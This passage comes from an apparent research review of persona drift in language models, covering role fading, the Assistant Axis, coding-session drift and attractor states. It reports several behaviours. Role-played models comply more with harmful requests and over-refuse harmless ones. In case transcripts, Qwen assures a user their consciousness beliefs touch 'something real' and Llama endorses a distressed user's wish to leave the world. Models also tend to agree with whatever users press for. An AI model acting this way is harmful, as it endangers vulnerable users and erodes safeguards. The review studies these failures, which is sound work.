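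The models lost their characters gradually in both kinds of dialogue, and faster when they were handling requests. Their personality scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the default model, which had no role. The researchers also looked for word patterns that distinguished the persona from the default at the beginning, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston, the conceited hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, and "As an AI" for the default. Over the dialogues, the persona's words became rarer and the default's more common. By the end, the number of distinguishing patterns had fallen by 41%. No dialogue filled more than about three quarters of a model's context window, so the system prompt was available throughout.

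The effect on safety was mixed. Giving the models a role initially made them more likely to comply with harmful requests, but this tendency faded. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, at first answered a question about causing pain in character, but refused outright after 102 rounds. Models with a role also started out refusing more harmless requests than the default did, and they refused even more during the interviews, which looks more like a new side effect than a return to normal. Late in one interview, Gemma refused to help stage a massacre for a television programme, a request it had answered in character at the start.

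Larger models kept their roles better, although even the largest lost some of the character. The findings on refusals are the most reliable, since the automatic judge agreed with a human rater 98% of the time. The judge and rater agreed only 58% of the time on the quality of answers to general tasks, partly because the two answers being compared were often equally good.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues still found a difference between interviews and requests when they compared dialogues with the same number of tokens. This fits the idea that a model infers its character from the conversation. A reply in which Gaston boasts about his childhood gives the model more evidence that it is playing Gaston, while a shortbread recipe gives it little, because any assistant could have written it.

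The decline during the interviews is harder to explain with that idea, because nearly every reply there should have strengthened the role, and Bigelow and colleagues' formula would predict a firmer persona. One possibility is that each reply is slightly less in character than the text it builds on, so the role weakens a little more each time. Cache models that write their own text behave this way, moving slightly back towards the fixed model with each word. Another possibility is that the system prompt is stronger evidence than the replies, and loses weight faster than they can make up for it.

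### What fills the gap

The mixing explanation needs three sources of influence to cover these results:

$$P = \lambda_s P_{\text{system}} + \lambda_r P_{\text{recent}} + (1-\lambda_s-\lambda_r)\,P_{\text{default}}.$$

Here λ_s is the weight of the system prompt and λ_r the weight of recent conversation. When λ_s falls, the other two weights must rise by the same total amount, but the formula does not determine which of them rises.

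In a hypothetical conversation, an agent is told to reply in French, and its partner, which writes in English, is told to be joyful. The agent's system prompt alone would always produce French, while the partner's text and the agent's default never would. The partner's text would produce a joyful reply 90% of the time, and the system prompt and the default would each do so 20% of the time. The agent starts with a weight of 0.8 on the system prompt and 0.2 on the default, and the weight on the system prompt later falls to 0.4.

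| | French replies | Joyful replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 80% | 20% |
| Later, if recent text gains the weight | 40% | 48% |
| Later, if the default gains the weight | 40% | 20% |

The loss of French looks the same in both cases, and only Li and colleagues' second score can distinguish them, because it measures how well the agent follows its partner's instruction. The agent increasingly followed that instruction, which shows that recent text gained influence. *SPASM* calls the same kind of failure "echoing", in which one simulated speaker gradually mirrors the other.

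Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models assigned a persona became more like themselves without one, in conversations where the scripted user had no character for them to adopt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites a similar finding that models stopped following users' constraints as a conversation went on and eventually returned to their usual way of responding. Ko and Geiping describe a related view that, in conversations with no human partner, a model's character converges on whatever training reinforced most.

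Even so, neither experiment isolates one source completely. Once a model has given a few replies in its default manner, those replies become part of the recent text and make further default replies more likely. An experimenter could separate the effect of recent text from that of the model's prior by rewriting the earlier replies so that they all stayed in character. If the next reply still moved towards the default, recent text could not be responsible.

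The mixing explanation also predicts that a model will lose a trait more easily if the trait goes against its defaults. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a climate activist who supports nuclear energy, a persona for which a model tends to give the stereotypical activist's answer. Chu, Pong and colleagues built personas from the American Trends Panel, a large opinion survey, and asked models to predict each respondent's answers. With a prompt and no dialogue, Llama-3.1-8B was right 29% of the time, and the paper attributes many such errors to generic answers from training. The default can therefore override an unusual trait before a conversation begins, and a study that doesn't measure the trait at the start could mistake this for fading.

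The system prompt also differs from other early text in the conversation, because developers train models to respond differently to instructions at different levels and give the system prompt a privileged place. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* tested this by removing a persona from the system prompt while leaving its traces in the conversation. It concludes that the system prompt is a particularly robust anchor, and that without it the persona's survival depends on what happens next in the conversation. In one example, the model returned to speaking as the persona after a direct contradiction, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate". The recent text evidently contained enough of the character to restore it.

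### Companions, patients and care assistants

A fading persona matters most in products where people come back for the character. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Wu, 2026) tested AI companions with ANCHOR, an audit of 2,008 synthetic conversations covering 27 personas and four models. The conversations followed nine interaction schedules, and the audit compared several ways of giving the model context and memories of earlier exchanges. No combination of model and settings reliably preserved the persona.

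ANCHOR measures the persona with a 102-item questionnaire and with judgements of individual replies, and the two measures disagree. This may be the split between self-description and behaviour that the coin experiments suggested. It could also come from the scoring, because the questionnaire results depended on which evaluator Wu used.

The audit also tested whether the models could recall the course of the relationship. They answered 44.4% of these questions correctly on average, and on questions about the user's own state they did little better than guessing among four options. Forgetting is separate from a change of character, but users may find the two hard to tell apart, because a companion that can no longer recall why they were upset last week will seem like somebody else even if its manner has not changed.

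Shorter conversations can produce much smaller changes. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had five models play patients from published cases and gave them a symptom questionnaire before and after nine neutral exchanges. Scores rose in four of the five models. The largest changes were in questions about restricting food, at 0.21 to 0.74 points on a scale from 0 to 6, and the paper describes the overall drift as clinically small. A patient fading into a helpful assistant would presumably report fewer symptoms, but these reported slightly more. However, the models' answers with no persona covered nearly the whole scale, so the default they might have returned to differs greatly between models.

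*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions in which an assistant had a defined role in older adults' care. About 10% of the assistant's turns departed from that role, and 160 sessions contained at least one lapse. In five of the six types of session, lapses were rare at the start and most common in the later middle. The lapse rate peaked at 30% in a check-in on memory and thinking, 70% to 80% of the way through, but never rose above 6% in sessions where people talked about their past. The sessions had different purposes, and the assistant may have faced harder tasks later on, so the timing alone does not show that the role was wearing off. The paper calls this analysis exploratory.

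### Short training as a rival explanation

Li and colleagues themselves attribute drift fundamentally to a mismatch between training and use, an explanation that does not depend on mixing. Developers had trained models to continue text or to give a single good reply, and then put them into open-ended conversations. This training does little to teach a model that an instruction from eight rounds ago still applies.

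This is plausible, particularly for the models of 2023. If developers rewarded one reply at a time, training would not have penalized a model for following its system prompt in the first reply but not in the tenth. Pretraining gives some practice at keeping a character, since the narrator of a novel usually sounds the same on page 300 as on page 1. But LLaMA2 could process only 4,096 tokens at once, or a few pages.

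If personas fade because models are trained on short conversations, training on longer ones should help. Ellmo's *Research Area 10*, a summary on a company website, describes an experiment that rewarded a model for consistency across whole conversations. Compared with the untrained model, consistency rose by 58.5% in open conversation and 20.6% in an educational setting. This is second-hand evidence from a company with an interest in simulated characters. The summary also reports that human raters barely agreed on what counted as consistent (0.063, where 0 is chance), so it is unclear how much people would notice the improvement.

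Such a result would also fit the mixing explanation, because training on long conversations could work by teaching a model to keep more weight on its system prompt. The two explanations are then compatible, since mixing describes what changes during a conversation and training on short conversations suggests why the model never learned to prevent that change.

If personas faded only because long conversations are unfamiliar to the model, an interview and a series of requests with the same number of tokens should weaken a role equally. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment, they did not. Unfamiliarity could still explain the difference, because requests that jump from recipes to football may also be less familiar to a model speaking as a vampire.

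Early drift is also hard to reconcile with the short-training explanation. *ContextEcho* studied the default persona rather than an assigned role, but some models in its programming sessions drifted almost immediately, well within the length of an ordinary training dialogue. It also examined 169 cases in which software replaced a long history with a shorter summary, and on average this barely changed the amount of drift. If length caused the drift, shortening the history should have reduced it, unless the summaries preserved the changed character along with the facts.

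## How the trained assistant persona gives way

A conversation can move a model away from its default persona even if the model was never assigned a role. Two studies from 2026 measured this movement, and their results on programming seem to conflict. *The Assistant Axis* found that models stay close to their default persona when they help with code, while *ContextEcho* found that most models drift in coding sessions.

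### Locating the default persona

To measure distance from the default persona, *The Assistant Axis* first had to establish how a network represents that persona internally. The study used three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 275 roles ranging from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan. Each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts per role. Character matters in answering these questions, which included what the speaker thinks of people who take credit for others' work. Another model judged whether each answer was fully in character, and the researchers averaged the network's internal activity over the answers that were, which gave one vector r_k for each role k.

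They then put the same questions to each model with no system prompt, or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself", and averaged that activity too. The Assistant Axis is the difference

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R} r_k,$$

where R is the number of roles the model managed to play fully. A reply's position on the axis is the dot product of its average activity with v. High values mean that the activity resembles the default persona's.

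Any two sets of replies differ, so the formula alone does not show that the axis means anything. Better evidence comes from the main direction along which the roles differ from each other, which the researchers found without using the default replies. This direction runs from ghosts and bards to evaluators and consultants, and it is close to the axis (a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer). The default persona sits almost at one end of it, but nearer the middle of the next nine directions.

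The direction also seems to exist before post-training. The base version of Gemma had nearly the same main directions, and steering base models towards the assistant end made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants. Post-training apparently selects a region in a space of characters formed during pretraining. These results are consistent with a prior over personas, but they don't show how strong it is.

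Steering the post-trained models changed how they presented themselves. When the researchers told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. After they steered its activity away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

### Four kinds of conversation

For the drift experiment, the researchers invented five users for each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional support and the philosophy of AI. Each user had 20 topics, which gave 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the users in separate runs.

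All three tested models stayed near their default persona when helping with code. In conversations about emotional problems and the nature of AI, their activity moved towards the role-playing end, whichever model played the user. Qwen and Llama were stable in writing conversations, but Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because some users asked for a particular literary voice. Llama drifted most in philosophy.

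A low position on the axis might only reflect a tone suited to the subject, since a reply to a frightened person should be warmer than a code review. But warmth alone may not explain the fall, because steering experiments on base models suggest that therapists belong near the assistant end.

The individual transcripts are more worrying than the averages. In one, Qwen at first answered cautiously when asked whether it was conscious. The user kept rejecting these answers and mentioned that family members were concerned. Qwen eventually replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real." In another, Llama first described its purpose as providing assistance, then claimed a special bond with a distressed user, and later endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages but prevented the activity from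 falling along the axis, the replies were much safer, so the fall probably contributed to the harm.

These cases show what can happen but not how often, because the people or models playing the users were imitating behaviour likely to cause trouble. In both, the model also ended up saying what the user had been pressing it to say, which a trained habit of agreement could produce without the model inferring anything about who is speaking.

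To study the link with harm more systematically, the researchers wrote 2,750 openings, each assigning one of the 275 roles and asking a harmless question. They followed every opening with each of 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. Distance therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance between openings.

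Much of the remaining variation in harmful answers depends on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Models near the assistant end very rarely complied with harmful requests. In its summary of the study, Anthropic interprets a move away from the assistant as a move away from the safeguards that companies add in post-training. That is plausible, but these models had received a role in the first message, so the experiment does not show whether a model that drifts to the same position over 15 turns is equally dangerous.

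### What the latest message predicts

The researchers also measured how well the user's latest message predicts the position of the reply. They converted 15,000 messages into embeddings and fitted a regression for each model. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position.

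If so, some of the apparent drift is a series of reactions to increasingly personal or strange questions. In the mixing formula, the last message would get nearly all the weight given to context. The regression can't establish this, however, because the last message also indicates what the earlier ones were about. The embedding of a confession is easy to tell from that of a bug report, and the messages before a confession were probably personal too. Putting the late messages into new conversations would show how much of the effect they produce without the earlier ones.

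The 10% figure is also less surprising than it looks. Suppose that the position depends on the latest message and nothing else. The change between two replies then depends on two messages, and the regression uses only the second. If successive positions have the same variance V and a correlation of c, the change has variance 2V(1 − c) and its covariance with the new position is V(1 − c). The share of the change that the new position explains is therefore

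$$R^2 = \frac{[V(1-c)]^2}{V \cdot 2V(1-c)} = \frac{1-c}{2}.$$

If c is 0.8, a reasonable value for a conversation that stays on one subject, this comes to 10%. The low figure therefore isn't evidence that messages have little effect on movement.

One case study suggests that earlier text also matters. The first message was an instruction to play a broker who dealt in inside information, and Qwen's position on the axis fell. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further, while questions such as how a hobby trader should do research raised it. After Qwen had answered enough research questions like this, its position was back in the assistant range. In half of the repeated runs, Qwen then refused a request about getting a fake passport, although it had gone along with the earlier unethical requests.

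The comparison is loose because the requests differed. But if ordinary explanations are evidence that an ordinary assistant is speaking, they should restore the default persona in roughly this way.

### Coding sessions and the filler control

*ContextEcho* measured drift in real work. Twenty-nine people donated 57 sessions with coding agents, programs in which a model reads files, runs commands and edits code, sometimes for hours. The main comparison between models uses one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps (messages from either side). At 12 points in that session, the researchers made a temporary copy of the conversation, asked the model to set the task aside and gave it a single probe.

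The main results use the five coding probes out of 25, including "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers from 0 to 3. For the probe about a favourite programming language, a reply that an AI has no personal preferences could score 3, while one that simply chose Python scored 0.

A comparison with an empty conversation would combine the effect of what the session says with the effect of having a lot of text in the context. So the researchers asked the same questions after filler, meaningless placeholder text with the same number of characters and the same division into turns. The drift gap is

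$$\Delta = \text{score after filler} - \text{score after session}.$$

If a model became less assistant-like only because its context was long, both scores would fall and the gap would be about zero. A positive gap means the content of the session lowered the score.

The measured effect of a coding session depends heavily on the control. In the tests across many sessions, which mostly used Claude Sonnet 5, real session text lowered the score by 0.68 compared with an empty conversation but by only 0.20 compared with placeholder text. If the two figures are directly comparable, placeholder text alone produces 0.48 of the fall, or about 70%, and researchers who compared only with an empty conversation would have attributed the whole fall to the coding session.

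Shuffled text from the same session and text from unrelated sessions moved the model about as far as the real history did, with differences of less than 0.02. So the effect seems to depend on the kind of text rather than on what happened in the particular session. Factual questions, such as 7 times 8, showed no gap in 21 of 22 models, so the models had not simply become confused.

The gap was also small for questions about identity, such as "Are you a person?", averaging 0.09 across six models that drifted, compared with 0.61 for the coding probes. The models still described themselves accurately but claimed tastes and experiences more readily. A program that counts features such as hedging phrases and reply length detected the same broad shift without a grader.

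### Different models, same text

The average gap ranged from −0.15 to +0.83 points across the 22 models tested at all 12 positions. A twenty-third model, Kimi K2.6, had a gap of 1.00 at the one position tested. Of the 23 models, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither the company nor whether the model was built for reasoning predicted the size of the gap. Anthropic's models covered nearly the full range, from −0.05 for Opus 4.1 to +0.83 for Haiku 4.5.

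A small gap can have two causes, and the mixing formula helps to distinguish them. Let F be a model's score after filler and C the score that the session text would favour by itself. If the text gets a weight of λ, the score after the session is λC + (1 − λ)F, so

$$\Delta = \lambda\,(F - C).$$

The gap is small if the model gives the text little weight, or if the text favours what the model would have said anyway. Nobody has measured C, so the last column of this table uses an illustrative value of 0.5 for every model.

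| Model | After filler | After session | Gap | Implied λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 | 0.48 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | +0.63 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | +0.38 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 1.05 | 0.75 | +0.30 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 | −0.13 |

Llama and Opus 4.1 both have gaps near zero, but for different reasons. Llama disclaims preferences after both filler and the coding session. Opus 4.1 already states preferences after filler, so it had little assistant register to lose, and its implied weight is too sensitive to small errors to mean much. Qwen 3 Next has a smaller gap than GPT-4o, but under this assumption its implied weight on the session is more than three times as large.

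The size of the gaps also depends on the grader. Across all 57 sessions, the main grader gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165, while the consensus of five graders was 0.037, and one of the five found a negative gap. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since every grader found more drift in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

Newer models were not consistently steadier. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest in *ContextEcho*, compared with 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

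Since these models received similar text, the differences must come largely from the models themselves. Post-training is an obvious candidate, because companies use it to shape how a model talks about its own preferences. Even after filler, scores range from 0.88 for Opus 4.1 to 2.95 for GPT-4o. But the models also differ in size and pretraining, and none of these experiments varied post-training alone.

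Ko and Geiping provide separate evidence that some models yield more easily than others. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, first against a copy of themselves and then against another model. Against a copy, each model's replies ended up in a characteristic region, even when neither side had a position to defend. For the debates between different models, Ko and Geiping measured how far a model's last reply had moved along the line from its own region to its partner's. The measure is much like a mixing weight, with 0 meaning no movement and 1 meaning all the way.

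In the debates, GPT-4.1 nano moved easily, while Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted its partners and pulled them towards its own style. Yet Haiku was among the models that drifted most in *ContextEcho*, so a model's susceptibility to drift seems to depend on the setting. This may be because Haiku wrote its own side of the debates and each reply reinforced its style, whereas in the coding session the assistant's side was already written when Haiku received it.

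### Is coding stable or not?

Conversation length is probably the least important difference between the two main studies. Conversations in *The Assistant Axis* had at most 15 turns, while the main coding session had thousands of steps. But Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step of that session, and Sonnet 4.6's gap rose from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. A short conversation would have been long enough to show the drift in these models.

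The choice of models explains more. Llama 3.3 70B was stable on code in both studies. The results do conflict for Qwen 3 32B, which stayed near the assistant end in the short coding conversations but had an average gap of 0.47 across the 57 donated sessions, with a positive gap in every one.

Most of that conflict probably comes from the papers measuring different things. *The Assistant Axis* recorded internal activity while the model was answering questions about code. *ContextEcho* interrupted the coding and asked the model about itself. A model can debug a program as an assistant should and still say, when asked, that it loves Python.

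*ContextEcho* tested how the two measures are related in Qwen 3 32B by steering the model's activity back along the Assistant Axis after it had read coding text. The activity returned towards the assistant end, but the grader's score fell by 0.24 instead of recovering. The test covered only one layer and a few steering strengths, but the result is a reason to treat position on the axis and the tone of self-description as separate.

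It also matters who wrote the replies in the context. In *The Assistant Axis*, each model wrote its own replies, and under Bigelow and colleagues' formula, every reply in the default persona is evidence for that persona. In the main session of *ContextEcho*, a Claude model had written the assistant's replies, so most of the 23 models were continuing another model's side of the conversation. This difference cannot fully explain the drift, because the session apparently came from Sonnet 4.5, which drifted by 0.63 on its own transcript.

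### Evidence and domain shift

Under the mixing explanation, the topic of a conversation should matter for two reasons. First, the topic is evidence about what kind of speaker is replying. People usually ask an assistant for a checklist, but they would expect a different sort of speaker to answer a demand to know what the air tastes like when the tokens run out. Second, the topic can cause domain shift, as in the older adaptive models. If developers train the assistant persona mostly on practical tasks, its default should be weaker in conversations about grief or machine consciousness. Both reasons predict the pattern in *The Assistant Axis*, and we would need to know what was in the models' training data to choose between them.

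Languages offer a rough test of domain shift, since the amount of web text in each language gives some idea of how much of it a model has seen. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis again in 31 languages with Qwen 3 32B, then measured where the model's default replies lay on the English axis, with no system prompt or earlier conversation. The less web text a language had, the further its default lay from the assistant end (a rank correlation of 0.83). This is what domain shift predicts, because the default is already weaker before any conversation could move it.

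But the English axis may be a poor measure for other languages. The axis that Yoo and colleagues extracted in Swahili had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with the English one, so a low position on the English axis may partly mean that the model represents its default persona differently in Swahili.

However, they also found that Qwen fully adopted the assigned roles in 82% of its replies in languages with plenty of text, but in only 38% where text was scarce. A weak default assistant persona in the languages with little text should have made the roles easier to adopt. Perhaps the model writes less well in those languages, which would weaken both the assistant persona and the roles.

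Domain shift does not easily explain drift in the donated coding sessions. Coding is one of the main things developers train these models to do, so a strong default should have survived there. The probe may be the unusual part, because users in training dialogues rarely interrupt debugging to ask the assistant about its favourite language. This explanation is reasonable, but it is post hoc and would need its own test.

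### Where length falls short

Length alone cannot explain several of these observations. Filler and session text of equal length led to different answers. Conversations about code and about loneliness diverged over the same number of turns. Qwen's broker became more like an assistant as its conversation grew longer. In the donated sessions, transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced about twice as much drift in the same model as transcripts from OpenAI's Codex CLI, although users of the two programs may also have done different work.

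Placeholder text seems to have caused most of Sonnet 5's fall from its score in an empty conversation, which is a problem for the mixing explanation. Such filler favours no particular character, so it should not change the model's belief about who is speaking. Perhaps pages of nonsense in the assistant's own turns are evidence that the speaker is not a careful assistant. Comparing several kinds of filler, such as encyclopedia articles and ordinary assistant replies on unrelated subjects, would show how much of the fall comes from length and how much from the strangeness of the text.

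## Whether drift keeps growing or levels off

Length alone is a poor predictor of drift, but a longer conversation usually contains more of the text that causes it. If every message slightly favours another character, the model could keep moving towards that character or stop partway, depending on how it uses older evidence.

### What each kind of forgetting predicts

In the earlier example, the odds were 99 to 1 in favour of the default persona, and each turn doubled the odds of another character. It takes log₂ 99, or about 6.6, doublings to make the odds even, so if all evidence keeps its full weight, the other character becomes more likely than the default at turn 7.

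Now suppose that each new turn multiplies the weight of older evidence by ρ, while the prior keeps its full weight. The latest turn is worth one doubling, the turn before it ρ, the one before that ρ², and so on. After n turns the total is

$$E_n = 1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{n-1} = \frac{1-\rho^n}{1-\rho},$$

which never exceeds 1/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9 the ceiling is 10 doublings. The total passes 6.6 at turn 11, and the odds settle at 2¹⁰/99, or about 10 to 1 for the other character. With ρ = 0.8 the ceiling is only 5 doublings, so the other character never catches up. The odds settle at 99/2⁵, or about 3 to 1 for the default.

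If the prior loses weight at the same rate, the default's lead after n turns is only 6.6ρⁿ. The crossover then comes when

$$\frac{1-\rho^n}{1-\rho} > 6.6\,\rho^n,$$

which for ρ = 0.8 is at turn 4. The odds go on to settle at 2⁵, or 32 to 1 for the other character. So the same discount factor can protect the default or remove it, and the discount factors fitted to coin flips do not show which case applies to a persona.

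Under the power law with α = 0.5, N turns amount to √N doublings. This total grows without limit and passes 6.6 at turn 44.

The table gives the probability of the other character under each rule.

| Turns | Full weight | Power law | Evidence discounted, ρ = 0.9 | Evidence discounted, ρ = 0.8 | Evidence and prior discounted, ρ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 24% | 5% | 15% | 9% | 70% |
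| 10 | 91% | 8% | 48% | 18% | 93% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 18% | 82% | 24% | 97% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 58% | 91% | 24% | 97% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 91% | 24% | 97% |

A short test could easily mislead about whether drift levels off. The power law eventually replaces the model's default, which discounted evidence with ρ = 0.8 never does. Yet at turn 20 the power law has moved the model less far, and it only moves ahead at turn 25.

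A flat curve is also ambiguous. It could mean that evidence for the other character has stopped building up, or that the character has fully taken over, in which case behaviour stays the same even if the evidence continues to grow.

### An equilibrium model

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off. They compared three openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B, with GPT-4.1, which served as the reference policy, a stand-in for a model that keeps to its goal. At each turn they computed

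$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,p_t),$$

where q_t is the tested model's set of probabilities for the next token and p_t is GPT-4.1's, given the same conversation and the original goal. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the letter-writer example.

In one task, the model had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone. Over eight turns, the user made requests that conflicted more and more with those rules, such as adding a personal anecdote. The other task used the τ-bench test, in which an agent handles shop orders and flight bookings. The tested model played the customer and had to stick to a goal.

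Dongre and colleagues describe the divergence with the equation

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t.$$

The change in divergence D_t from one turn to the next is modelled as the combination of a systematic change g, random noise η_t, and the effect δ_t of any correction, such as a reminder. If g is negative at high divergence and positive at low divergence, it acts as a restoring force, and the divergence fluctuates around an equilibrium. Fitting the straight line D_{t+1} − D_t = a + bD_t gives an estimate of that equilibrium, −a/b, where the expected change is zero. In the rewriting task, the estimate was 14.8 for Llama 70B and 20.4 for Llama 8B. All the fitted slopes b were negative, which is consistent with a restoring force. In τ-bench, the divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band, and another model's ratings of the replies were stable or slightly better in later turns.

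The negative slopes are weak evidence for a restoring force. Suppose the divergence is a fixed level plus independent noise at each turn. A lower value will then usually follow a high one. If V is the variance of D_t, its covariance with the next change is −V, so the fitted slope is −1. The slopes for Llama 70B were −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them, almost exactly what pure noise would produce.

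One fit contradicts the interpretation that drift settles at an equilibrium. For Llama 8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44, so under the fitted equation a deviation from the equilibrium would switch sign and grow by 44% each turn. The most likely cause is too little data. Eight turns contain only seven changes, and the reported rank correlations are consistent with fits to seven points.

Eight turns are also too few to rule out slow growth. The scatter around Llama 70B's fit had a standard deviation of about 4.3. If the scatter is independent from turn to turn, the standard error of a linear trend over eight turns is 4.3/√42, or about 0.7 per turn. A steady rise of one unit per turn would usually go undetected, but it would add 100 units over 100 turns.

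The reference model, GPT-4.1, received the same growing conversation, so the divergence could stay flat while the conversation pulled both models in the same direction. A reference model given only the original goal would avoid this problem, but it would also count every sensible response to new information as divergence.

### Longer conversations

*ContextEcho* covers far more steps. It measured four Anthropic models at closely spaced early steps. Three drifted within the first 25 steps and then showed no clear trend, while the fourth, Opus 4.1, showed no drift at any step. The drift gap for Haiku 4.5 was 0.80 at step 25, 1.00 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,500. The gap for Sonnet 4.6 at the same steps was 0.68, 0.72 and 0.60. Across all 57 donated sessions, the average gap was 0.04 smaller in the last third of a session than in the first.

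This apparent ceiling may come from the design of the test. *ContextEcho* describes its contexts as about 30,000 characters long, and most of its results across the 57 sessions use a window of fixed size. A model that receives the same amount of text at every checkpoint doesn't have more evidence to respond to as the session goes on, whatever its rule for forgetting. When the researchers repeated the test with full histories, the gap changed by only 0.01 from beginning to end, but the uncertainty range (−0.17 to +0.18) includes changes as large as the average gap (0.165).

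In shorter conversations about philosophy and emotional support, *The Assistant Axis* found that the model's internal activity often kept moving away from the assistant end from turn to turn, though in some cases it started far from that end. In some writing conversations, it started far from the assistant end and moved back towards it. These conversations lasted at most 15 turns, so they can't show where the movement would stop.

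Drift away from an instructed persona naturally stops once the model behaves as it would with no role. The models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested seem not to have reached that point, because more than half of the word patterns that distinguished the persona from the default remained after 100 rounds. Their dialogues were longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot use, so for most users the speed of fading matters more than where it ends.

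### Replies that become evidence

A chatbot's context fills largely with its own words, whereas a dictation system's cache fills with the speaker's. In the Brooks transcripts, ChatGPT wrote more than 90% of the text. Each reply is evidence about the character that will write the next one. A cache model that copies its own output at a fixed rate still returns slowly to its fixed probabilities, but language models can respond to repetition much more strongly than a cache model does.

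Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, repeated a sentence up to 100 times in the context of a 750-million-parameter transformer they had trained on Wikipedia text, and recorded the probability of the sentence's tokens at each repetition. A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Further repetitions raised the probabilities more, until they levelled off. They call this the self-reinforcement effect. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) confirmed the effect in later models, all of which gave a sentence a much higher probability after ten repeats.

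Xu and colleagues tested exact repetition and found that sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability gained probability faster and reached higher ceilings than strings of random words. If the same holds for style, a model's own typical phrases should reinforce themselves more strongly than someone else's. That might help explain why different models end up in different places, but a persona can persist without repeating any sentence exactly.

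Under the discounting formula, feedback could create more than one stable state. Suppose the user's messages are neutral, ρ is 0.9, the prior keeps its full weight, and each reply adds two doublings for the character that wrote it. A long run of replies in one character contributes up to 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20 doublings. The default starts with a lead of 6.6 doublings, which grows to nearly 27 if it writes the replies, but if the other character writes them, that character ends up ahead by more than 13. Either character can therefore sustain itself through its own replies, and an early push could decide which one does.

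If each reply adds only half a doubling, the limit is 5, and even a long run in the other character cannot outweigh the default. The conversation then tends to return to the default once the user stops pushing. So feedback doesn't always cause runaway drift, and its effect depends on how strong the default is and how much each reply adds.

Sampling and training also affect whether a model gets stuck in repetition loops. Xu and colleagues found that loops arise mainly when the software always picks the most probable token, and they suggest that random sampling helps break them. They then trained the model on artificial repetitions so that each further repeat became less probable. This greatly reduced loops without making the model's predictions worse.

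### Attractor states

Conversations between two copies of a model are a good place to look for this feedback, because no person adds new text. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing before release, describes conversations in which both copies were given an open-ended prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence, then to profuse thanks, and then to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages meant as silence.

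Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that a system tends to approach from many starting points, and said it had emerged without intentional training. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Bowman and Fish, Jake Eaton described the pattern as "some sort of feedback loop". Ko and Geiping cite a more specific proposal, that each copy responds a little more warmly than its partner did and these small increases add up.

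Ko and Geiping apply the 90% figure to the whole progression, but the system card gives it only for the turn to consciousness and uses "most" for the later spiritual themes.

The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where Claude had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, instead of conversing freely. In one test, Claude began by planning a criminal network and ended with short Buddhist phrases. But when the two copies of Claude could end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before any spiritual language appeared, so the state depended on an arrangement that forced the conversation to continue.

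Ko and Geiping ran debates between copies of the same model, and these also led to characteristic end states. After the researchers subtracted each topic's average from the embeddings, replies from different models started in roughly the same region and gradually separated. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

These end states were mostly recognisable styles of conversation. A judge model scored eight traits from 0 to 1, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored far higher than the others for commenting on the conversation itself (0.33, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5). Grok 4.1 was critical and rarely agreed, while Nemotron was intense and agreed most of the time. A neutral discussion did not make the models' opinions increasingly extreme.

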